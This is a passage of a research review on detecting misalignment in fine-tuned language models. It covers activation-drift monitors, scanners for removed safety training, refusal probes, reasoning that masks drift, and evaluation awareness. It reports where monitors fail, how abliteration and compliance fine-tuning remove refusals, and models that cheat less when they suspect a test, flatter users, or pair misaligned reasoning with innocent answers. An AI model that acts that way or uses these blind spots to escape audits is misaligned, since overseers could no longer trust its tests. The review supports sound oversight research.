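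The monitor gives little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the behavioural crossover in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. An alarm at the crossover is still useful because the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, which may have learned nearly everything the training was meant to teach. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code had completed on average 93% of their task learning by the last checkpoint that showed no statistically significant loss of alignment.

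Good performance also depends on suitable dangerous examples for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint for Qwen and Gemma and 85% for Llama. Two of the three test datasets also contain harmful advice, so including the medical data in calibration probably made those tests much easier. In a later analysis, they removed all harmful advice from calibration but added stories endorsing reckless sports, and the monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous advice checkpoints. It missed 68% without the sports stories, which left only three dangerous calibration checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. A company that wanted such a monitor would therefore have to misalign its own model on purpose, preferably in several ways.

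### Why the amount of drift is not enough

The seven measurements tend to change together. In a principal component analysis of the calibration runs, a single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation in drift. Movement along this axis mostly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, so the distance a checkpoint has moved along it might seem a natural measure of danger.

Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis, but the one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, and the random forest uses those profiles. Long harmless training can also produce a lot of drift. During 626 steps on Alpaca, all four models stayed below 6% misalignment, but an alarm based only on the main axis went off at about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues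 largely fixed this by using a different classifier that also took the number of training steps as input.

A matched control tests more directly whether the monitor responds to dangerous content. For each reckless sports story, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious one from the same prompt. Nghiem and colleagues then trained each model on 1,000 stories of one kind or the other, with three seeds for each.

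| Model | Observed misalignment, dangerous vs safe stories | Predicted misalignment, dangerous vs safe stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% vs 0% | 14.7% vs 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% vs 0% | 16.3% vs 3.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% vs 0% | 16.3% vs 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% vs 0.5% | 6.4% vs 2.5% |

For Llama, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was only about a fifth as high. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, missing four of eight dangerous checkpoints. These results are good evidence that the monitor measures more than generic drift. But the paired stories may also differ in length or style, and Rao and colleagues found that length alone can affect misalignment results.

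### Comparison with simpler measurements

Nghiem and colleagues also tested regressors that used other measurements for the same task. The table reports the persona vector's results from the regressor selected using calibration data, but each other measurement's results from whichever regressor missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
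|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of each layer's LoRA update | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components of activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

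The seven directions improve on the persona vector mainly by giving fewer false alarms, but this advantage depends on the regressor. They gave 11.6% false alarms with gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, and 21.1% with a weighted sum. In cross-validation on the calibration data, the three regressors differed by barely a percentage point of balanced accuracy, so a developer could easily have picked a worse one.

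Alignment-related directions worked much better than neutral or random ones. Seven directions for neutral qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. But the trait names don't explain why the monitor works. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8%, while harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking combined missed 29.0% (63 of 217), including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. The directions overlap, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating each one as a separate gauge of its trait, so a fall along the honesty direction doesn't show that the model has started to lie.

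### When the calibration no longer fits

The monitor became less reliable when a new run differed from the ones used for calibration:

| Change since calibration | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded system prompts for extracting the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| A larger model, Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% |
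| A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
| Training starts from an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

Under LoRA, drift along the main axis builds up over about 60 steps. Under full fine-tuning, it levels off by step 10, the first checkpoint after training begins, so the amount of drift no longer shows how far misalignment has progressed. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues found that threshold using the true labels, which a developer would not have.

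Recalibrating on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the monitor's miss rate on that model from 100% to 16.4%, but recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for the model that was misaligned at the start. An auditor would therefore need to check the reference model's behaviour before relying on measurements of drift from it.

### A predictor without a guaranteed false alarm rate

The monitor's 2.0% false alarm rate was observed on 251 checkpoints and is not a guaranteed limit like that of a permutation test. The monitor is also applied separately at each of a run's 13 checkpoints, without controlling the chance of at least one false alarm across the run.

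The monitor estimates whether misalignment exceeds 6%. This is more useful than a permutation test on activations, which would reject the null hypothesis of no difference for almost any fine-tune, as Zolfaghari's control suggests.

A tester could guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate, although Nghiem and colleagues did not do so. The tester would train 19 harmless fine-tunes that played no part in fitting the regressor, record the highest predicted misalignment rate in each run, and raise an alarm if a new run's predicted rate ever exceeded all 19 values. If the new run is also harmless and comes from the same population of training runs, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the new run is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee would not apply if a customer's dataset were harmless but unlike any of the 19, and it would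 not ensure that the monitor detects a harmful run.

### Scanning a model for altered safety training

Drift monitoring requires checkpoints from throughout training, but someone who downloads an open-weight model has only the finished weights. They may want to know whether anyone has removed the model's safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a scanner for this purpose on 14 models.

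The scanner uses 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It takes the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, then measures how many standard deviations apart the groups lie along it. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2.0 is critical. The scanner repeats this for two related concepts, resistance to injected instructions and the ability to refuse. If a trusted copy of the original model is available, a second check requires the two models' directions to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the separation to change by less than 20%.

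Messenger distinguishes four kinds of modification. Compliance is the rate at which the models went along with 20 harmful requests.

| Modification | Separation | Similarity to original direction | Compliance | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed (two base models, two Dolphin models) | 0.5–1.4 | 0.38 for one Dolphin model | 75–95% | Both checks |
| Abliteration of Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 0.55 | 93% | Both checks |
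| Abliteration of Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 | 0.83 | 100% | Second check, according to Messenger |
| Fine-tuning for compliance (DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.5 | Preserved | 97% | Neither |

Abliteration finds the direction associated with refusal and edits the model so that the model can no longer use that direction. The two abliterated models come from different versions of this technique, and the Gemma version rotated the direction only slightly. By Messenger's own limits, it is doubtful that the second check detects the Gemma edit. At the layer where the scanner would normally read Gemma, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity drops below 0.8 only at some other layers.

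In cross-validation, the scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). For one of the four misclassified models, the official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the label was arguably wrong, because the model failed the scan and also complied with 95% of the harmful requests. Across all the models, separation correlated negatively with compliance (−0.55, p = 0.043), but the rank correlation of −0.42 was not significant.

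The separations are uncertain because they are estimated from only 16 pairs. The median 95% interval is 3.4 standard deviations wide, more than twice the gap between the pass and critical thresholds. The scanner also measures the separation on the same pairs that defined the direction, which biases the result upwards. For one small Llama model, the reported value of 8.4 lies above its interval of 3.6 to 8.0. A scan takes less than a minute, so it is a reasonable first check, but Messenger recommends behavioural testing even for models that pass.

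### Refusal signals that survive while refusals fail

DarkIdol separates harmful from harmless requests as clearly as an ordinary safe model, but still answers the harmful ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues examined a Llama model that they had trained to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. They used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which tokens already score highest there. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance tokens rose earlier and higher, so the model complied.

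Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the margin between refusal and compliance. This doesn't show where the damage occurred, because the model computes its token scores directly from that state, so copying it should restore nearly everything in any case. In another experiment, starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights. This is consistent with the model still recognising harmful requests, though the phrase might have made it refuse harmless ones too.

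Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight aligned models, and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes worked almost perfectly in every version (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

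The result was different a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template (the markers that follow a request and signal the start of the model's reply). In the 84 versions whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, the probes kept a median of 38% of their original separation there, compared with 87% in the others. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). Some change at this position is normal, because the model computes the first token of its reply there. A probe for request length also got worse in every version, but its decline was much less closely related to the loss of refusals.

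These results qualify the idea that late layers override an intact signal. The versions that had lost refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. The token position matters at least as much as the layer, which may explain why the scanner missed DarkIdol. Messenger's sample code reads the last token of a prompt without a chat template, and if the scans did the same, they read the position where the signal survives.

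Nghiem and colleagues did read activations at the end of the chat template. Their monitor could still miss lost refusals, because they calibrated it on open-ended questions and excluded refusals from the scoring. The long Alpaca runs counted as harmless under that scoring. Cao and colleagues found that LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on their seven main models. The training settings differed, so this doesn't prove that the monitor's Alpaca models also lost refusals, but a low predicted misalignment rate would not rule that out.

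### Recognising a harmful request and predicting the reply

A model can recognise a harmful request and safely refuse it, so a probe that detects harmful requests doesn't necessarily predict harmful replies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, tested both tasks. Their probes detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the pooled scores of three safety judges. The probes scored 0.83 at predicting unsafe replies, and the judges scored 0.84. The experiment had flaws, including that item numbers correlated with the labels and that some requests appeared in both the training and test data.

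In a second study that corrected these problems, Li and colleagues trained new probes on judges' verdicts about the replies. Using only the prompt, these probes predicted unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. The Llama probe still reached 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so it was not just detecting harmful topics. For example, when Llama refused a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, a probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, while the probe for unsafe replies gave 0.069.

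Activations can therefore predict behaviour if the probe is trained on behaviour, as Nghiem and colleagues' regressors were. But Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on a single fixed model, whereas an auditor needs a probe that still works after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues' results with frozen probes are somewhat encouraging. At the end of the chat template, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models that had lost refusals, and those models complied with the requests whose activations had drifted furthest towards the harmless side.

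## Measuring known doses of harmful training data

Drift along trait directions is useful to an auditor only if behaviour changes with it. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measures drift and behaviour on the same fine-tunes, and controls the share of harmful answers in the training data, which he calls the dose. One of the models can reason in writing before it answers. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, its answers looked unchanged with reasoning switched on but much worse with reasoning switched off.

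### Mixing harmful and correct medical advice

Kaplan fine-tuned two open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. The training data came from Turner and colleagues, who in 2025 published both correct and subtly harmful answers to the same medical questions. Every medical fine-tune used the same 6,000 questions. The dose was the percentage of these questions given harmful answers, from 0% to 100%. To raise the dose, Kaplan replaced more of the correct answers with harmful ones, so each larger dose contained every harmful answer in the smaller ones. He trained Qwen at 11 doses and Llama at four, using LoRA and the same settings throughout.

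The 0% fine-tune serves as the matched control for all the others.

To measure behaviour, he used three batteries of questions:

- The self-interest battery has 30 questions on whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require.
- The oversight battery has 30 questions on whether the model would accept being stopped or modified.
- The harmful-request battery has 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the aligned response is to refuse.

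Each question in the first two batteries has six paraphrases, which makes 180 prompts per battery. Every model answered every prompt twice. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, classified each reply as aligned or not, counting hedged or conditional replies as not aligned. Drift is the percentage of a fine-tune's replies that were aligned minus the same percentage for the 0% control, so negative drift means the fine-tune was less aligned than the control.

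Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run of seven traits. In that run, the overall score of the 100% fine-tune fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, but aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Picking the traits with the largest falls tends to exaggerate those falls, so he wrote new questions for the main experiments. On the new questions, aligned answers on self-interest fell by 12 points.

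### The null test and the smallest detectable drift

Every model answered every prompt twice, so Kaplan could run a null test on each model by comparing its two samples, which have a true difference of zero. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the 95% interval excluded zero twice for self-interest (the average number expected by chance), once for oversight, and never for harmful requests.

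This null test can miss some errors. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its self-interest scores varied by up to about 3 points, and two samples taken on one server can't show that variation. The test also can't confirm Kaplan's argument that a judge's errors cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. Two samples from one model share a writing style, so their scores would match even if the classifier systematically misread the style of a fine-tuned model.

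Kaplan computes confidence intervals by resampling the 30 questions with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each question's paraphrases together, and recalculating the drift each time. For the 100% dose with reasoning off, the correlation between paraphrases tripled the variance of the comparison, so 360 pairs of replies carried about as much information as 120 independent pairs. For the 75% dose with reasoning on, the correlation had almost no effect on the variance.

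The minimum detectable drift is the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, which again equals 2.8 standard errors. For example, the self-interest interval for the 75% dose with reasoning on runs from −3.2 to +1.4 points. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.2 points, and the minimum detectable drift is about 3.3. Kaplan's own figure is 3.2:

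| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% vs 0% dose | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% vs 0% dose | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% dose vs unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Across all the reported comparisons, the smallest change the test can detect is about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. The unmodified Qwen complied with 13% of the harmful requests, and the test could therefore easily miss a doubling of that rate.

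More questions would make the test more sensitive, but a better classifier would hardly help, because the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' replies.

### Why very low rates need thousands of replies

Studies of emergent misalignment in open-weight models often report rates below 1%. Suppose that a model's rate of misaligned replies rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the formula for yes-or-no scores, detecting the rise with 80% power takes

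n = 7.84 × [0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991] / 0.005² ≈ 4,050

independent replies from each model, in line with Kaplan's figure of about 4,000. If clustering tripled the variance, as it did in his worst case, the requirement would rise to about 12,000. Some designs can't meet it by collecting more replies at all. The original evaluation by Betley and colleagues used eight questions, so a tester who wants to generalise to other questions has only eight independent units, however many replies each question gets.

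Kaplan recommends questions on which the model's starting rate of misaligned answers isn't near 0% or 100%, because the same change in a model's inclinations usually shifts the rate much more in the middle of the scale. If fine-tuning doubles the odds of a misaligned answer, a starting rate of 0.4% rises to 0.8%, and detecting the rise takes about 5,900 replies per model. A starting rate of 15% rises to 26%, which takes only about 200 replies per model to detect. The test can still be less precise in percentage points on such questions. It was less precise for Llama, which gave aligned answers to about 63% of the self-interest prompts, than for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave them to about 95%.

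### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The table gives the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, at five of the doses. The last two columns show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
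|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

A tester who examined the 75% fine-tune only with reasoning on would have had good statistical grounds for passing it. The 90% confidence interval for its drift lies within 2.9 points of zero, which would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 3 points. A second training run with another seed gave a drift of −2.3 points. But with reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the control.

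The result of a behavioural test therefore applies to a set of weights together with the settings used to run them. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A company could certify a model with reasoning on, then serve it to customers with reasoning off, even though it would have failed in that setting. Tests of the weights would not detect the switch, because the weights are the same.

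A finer scale did not reveal the hidden drift either. A second judge model rated the replies from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, its average score for the 75% fine-tune was only 0.02 below the control's. The control already had the top score on 97% of its replies, which left little room to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

A count of the prompts on which Qwen ran out of tokens before reaching an answer did separate the fine-tuned versions from the original. With reasoning on, the model could write up to 8,000 tokens per reply, and the original almost never hit that limit before answering. The 0% fine-tune did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, and the 100% fine-tune on 40%. A two-sample test on this count would detect training on correct medical advice almost as easily as training on harmful advice.

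### How a little reasoning hides the drift

To find out how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift, Kaplan stopped the model after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and made it answer. The figures are again drift in self-interest, in percentage points:

| Limit on reasoning | 75% dose | 100% dose |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 tokens | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 tokens | −1.7 | −15.6 |
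| 4,096 tokens | −4.4 | −16.9 |

At the 75% dose, allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift, even though most of these runs hit the limit before the model had finished reasoning. At the 100% dose, the same limit removed about half, and raising it beyond 1,024 tokens removed no more.

The table also shows that the headline figure of −30.4 is imprecise. A limit of zero gives the model the same prompt as switching reasoning off, but the drift at 75% was −20.9 here and −22.9 in a third experiment. All three figures are large, and any of them would lead to the same conclusion.

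Kaplan's handling of unfinished replies may also have hidden some drift. In the main experiments, he discarded any reply that ran out of tokens and asked again. When he instead interrupted the reasoning, with a 4,096-token limit, he could still detect a drift of 4.4 points at the 75% dose. The interrupted runs looked somewhat worse than those the model finished by itself, although the confidence intervals overlap.

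He then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler, either repeated dots or one sentence over and over. At the 75% dose, the drift was about 15 points with either filler, compared with 23 points with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The evidence that filler has any effect is weak, since only one of the four intervals for the difference between filler and no reasoning excluded zero.

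Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly changed the model's direct answers. This would explain why even dots might help, if they put the model into its usual reasoning mode. If this explanation is right, the protection should disappear when the harmful training answers include reasoning, but nobody in this study tested that.

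Another explanation is that reasoning can let the model's original safety training override what it learned later. This fits the finding that real reasoning helps clearly more than filler.

The third explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning makes every version of the model more aligned, including the control, which leaves less room for differences between versions. A rough calculation shows that this can't fully explain the small drift measured with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the control gave misaligned answers 12.2% of the time and the 75% fine-tune 42.6%, so the harmful data multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 5.3. With reasoning on, the control's rate was 3.4%. If the odds had again risen by a factor of 5.3, the fine-tune's rate would have been about 16%, a drift of 12 points, but the measured drift was only 1.2 points.

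A more worrying possibility is that the model reasons its way to a misaligned position and then writes an innocent answer. Kaplan reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this pattern in 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses of a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Kaplan scored the last part of the reasoning behind each self-interest answer and found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% fine-tune. The opposite pattern was more common at the 100% dose, where 22 of 335 replies had aligned reasoning and a misaligned answer. The check is crude because he had validated the classifier on answers, not on reasoning.

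### Activation readings on the same fine-tunes

Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' published code to measure how far each fine-tune had moved along their seven trait directions. He chose one layer per model beforehand and took the readings there with reasoning off. The table compares Qwen's power-seeking reading with its drift in self-interest. Each figure is a percentage of the shift at the 100% dose.

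| Harmful share | Power-seeking reading | Drift, reasoning off | Drift, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% | 7% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% | 10% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 72% |

The activations rise with the dose much as behaviour does with reasoning off. A developer reading them would have had warning of the 75% fine-tune, which a behavioural test with reasoning on missed. The developer couldn't have used them to predict what the model says after reasoning, since Kaplan read them from the prompt, before the model reasoned. An outside auditor who can't read activations can get much of the same information by switching reasoning off.

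But these figures measure only the movement beyond the 0% control. Training on correct medical advice alone had already moved Qwen's reading on the power-seeking direction by about twice as much as the harmful answers then added, yet the 0% fine-tune gave answers no more self-interested than the original model's. An auditor who compared these two models and took the direction's name literally would have wrongly reported a large rise in power-seeking.

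Nghiem and colleagues were more successful than Kaplan at separating harmful from harmless training without a control for each new model. Their regressor combined all seven trait readings, whereas Kaplan examined them one at a time. His result is therefore evidence against relying on a single reading, not against the whole approach.

The readings also depend on the training seed. Two fine-tunes on identical data differed by 16% of the full shift for power-seeking and 22% for confidence. At the 25% dose, the power-seeking reading had moved by 20% of the full shift, barely more than a change of seed can produce. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the training run. Kaplan's estimate of the seed effect is also uncertain, because it comes from only three pairs of training runs.

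### What the matched control isolates and what it hides

Comparing a fine-tune with a matched control shows whether the suspect data caused the change. It removes the effects of everything the two fine-tunes share, such as the medical subject and further training itself. This works well for self-interest, because training on correct advice did not make either model detectably worse.

However, the Llama control, which was trained on correct advice, refused 19 points fewer harmful requests than the unmodified model, and the control for Qwen with reasoning off refused 31 points fewer. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with what Qi and colleagues and Cao and colleagues found after other harmless fine-tuning. Subtracting the control's score excludes this drop in refusals from the result.

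The refusal rates for Qwen with reasoning on show how the choice of reference changes the answer. The unmodified model refused 87.1% of the harmful requests, the control 78.6%, and the 100% fine-tune 62.3%. Measured from the control, the fine-tune lost 16 points, and measured from the unmodified model it lost 25. The first figure estimates the effect of the harmful answers. A regulator who certified the unmodified model needs the second, because customers are exposed to the whole loss, whatever caused it. (With only 35 requests, the difference between the unmodified model and the control is within the noise here.)

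A control model that has already lost many refusals can also make the effect of harmful data look smaller, because there are fewer refusals left to lose. Kaplan therefore recommends testing all three models twice each on the same server.

In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, however, the controls barely changed. These researchers trained for one pass through the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, whereas Kaplan trained for two passes at four times that rate. This may explain part of the difference.

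The comparison also depends on how closely the control data match the harmful data. For a second topic, risky financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so Kaplan had another model write prudent answers of similar length and tone. Compared with this control, the risky advice lowered Llama's rate of aligned self-interest answers by 41 points and Qwen's, with reasoning on, by 6. Because different models wrote the two sets of answers, some of the difference could come from style. Style is unlikely to explain an effect as large as Llama's, but the effect on Qwen is much less certain.

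### Small models and a single main reviewer

Both of Kaplan's models are small, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and he trained most doses only once. The apparent jump between the 75% and 90% doses with reasoning on is based on single runs at 90%, 95% and 99%, though these gave similar results. Reasoning may hide a different range of doses in larger models. Chua and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar harmful advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. They used only wholly correct or wholly harmful data, so their result agrees with Kaplan's at 100% but doesn't show what happens at 75%.

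The definition of an aligned answer depends largely on one person, Kaplan, who reviewed every question himself. To check the classifier, he labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60, without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier matched their labels on 96% of the replies that took a clear position on the model's own behaviour. A larger group of reviewers might not agree that a hedged answer about accepting shutdown is misaligned, and labelling such answers differently would change the measured rates.

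The main results probably don't depend on such borderline cases. The classifier also labelled some replies that misunderstood the question, for instance by discussing the user's situation instead of the model's. When Kaplan excluded these replies, the drift at the 75% dose with reasoning off went from −30.4 to −27.5. The 6-point effect of financial advice on Qwen shrank to 4.5, and its interval then included zero.

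### Test-like questions and models that notice them

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a behavioural comparison can miss a harmful change. The null test can't reveal this, because the model would recognise the test both times. Kaplan's questions look like tests. Two judge models gave them an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user.

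Across the 30 self-interest questions, Kaplan found essentially no correlation between how test-like a question looked and how much the answers drifted. This is only weak evidence that looking like a test didn't affect the results. With so few questions, a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction could still have produced a measured correlation near zero, and Kaplan had no real user questions to compare these with.

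He also counted how often the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning. The original Qwen and all the medical fine-tunes he checked did so on 11% to 15% of the prompts. The share rose to 75% when he placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, but the self-interest answers did not change. Evidently, a model can mention a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, similarly argues that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness it measures.

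Larger and newer models are a more serious concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article about AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

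The 96% figure doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same criticism of Anthropic's own audits. A judge model flagged 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made. But Anthropic published few or no estimates of the direction or size of the effect.

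A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how such an effect could distort a comparison of checkpoints. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable received a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
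|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 | 23 points | 46 points |

A tester whose prompts resembled a benchmark would have measured twice as large an improvement as one whose prompts didn't. The experiment covers one task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. Still, it shows that using the same prompts for both checkpoints doesn't remove the problem if an update changes how the model responds to signs that it is being tested.

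Testers can reduce the risk by choosing prompts that models are less likely to recognise as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how well a model recognises evaluations and how recognisable a given benchmark is. Measuring recognisability for both checkpoints, not just the reference model, would show whether awareness had changed along with behaviour. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use, or also reading activations, but did not test either defence against a model that deliberately hides its drift.

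### Equal misalignment rates and different behaviours

In Kaplan's preliminary run, the score across all seven traits barely moved while one of them fell by 18 points. Domingues and colleagues tested how common this problem is by measuring 104 fine-tunes in two ways. One was the conventional single rate, the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions of Betley and colleagues. The other was a profile of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, based on 3,202 test items. They removed items on the same subject as each fine-tune's training data to avoid counting the training task itself.

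The single rate is a reasonable guide to the overall size of a change, as its rank correlation with the average shift across the eight behaviours was 0.84. It is a much poorer guide to which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour where the two differed most was 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Comparing a fine-tune with itself on different random selections of test items gave a gap of only 0.07, so sampling noise doesn't explain the larger gap.

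Behaviour can also change when the rate is zero. On average over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination moved 18% of the way towards its worst possible rate. Training on one set of misaligned mathematics data also gave 0.00, while deception moved 31% of the way. The single rate tracked deception worse than any other behaviour. Part of the shift in deception may reflect lost knowledge, because the benchmark scores deception against reference answers. However, separate tests of the models' abilities suggest that this isn't the main cause.

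Testing eight behaviours separately makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and the eight tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 34%. Testing each behaviour at the 0.625% level limits the overall false alarm rate to at most 5%, but each test then needs about 63% more replies to keep its power at 80%.

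## Searching for changes that no one chose to score

Even a profile of eight behaviours doesn't show changes in any other behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, but no evaluation in its release process measured sycophancy. Any test on a predefined score, such as a toxicity audit, has the same limitation. The alternative is to search for differences between the two models, then test the differences found.

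### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

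| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage from a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Impressions from extended use | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
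| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None |

The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later said this decision was wrong.

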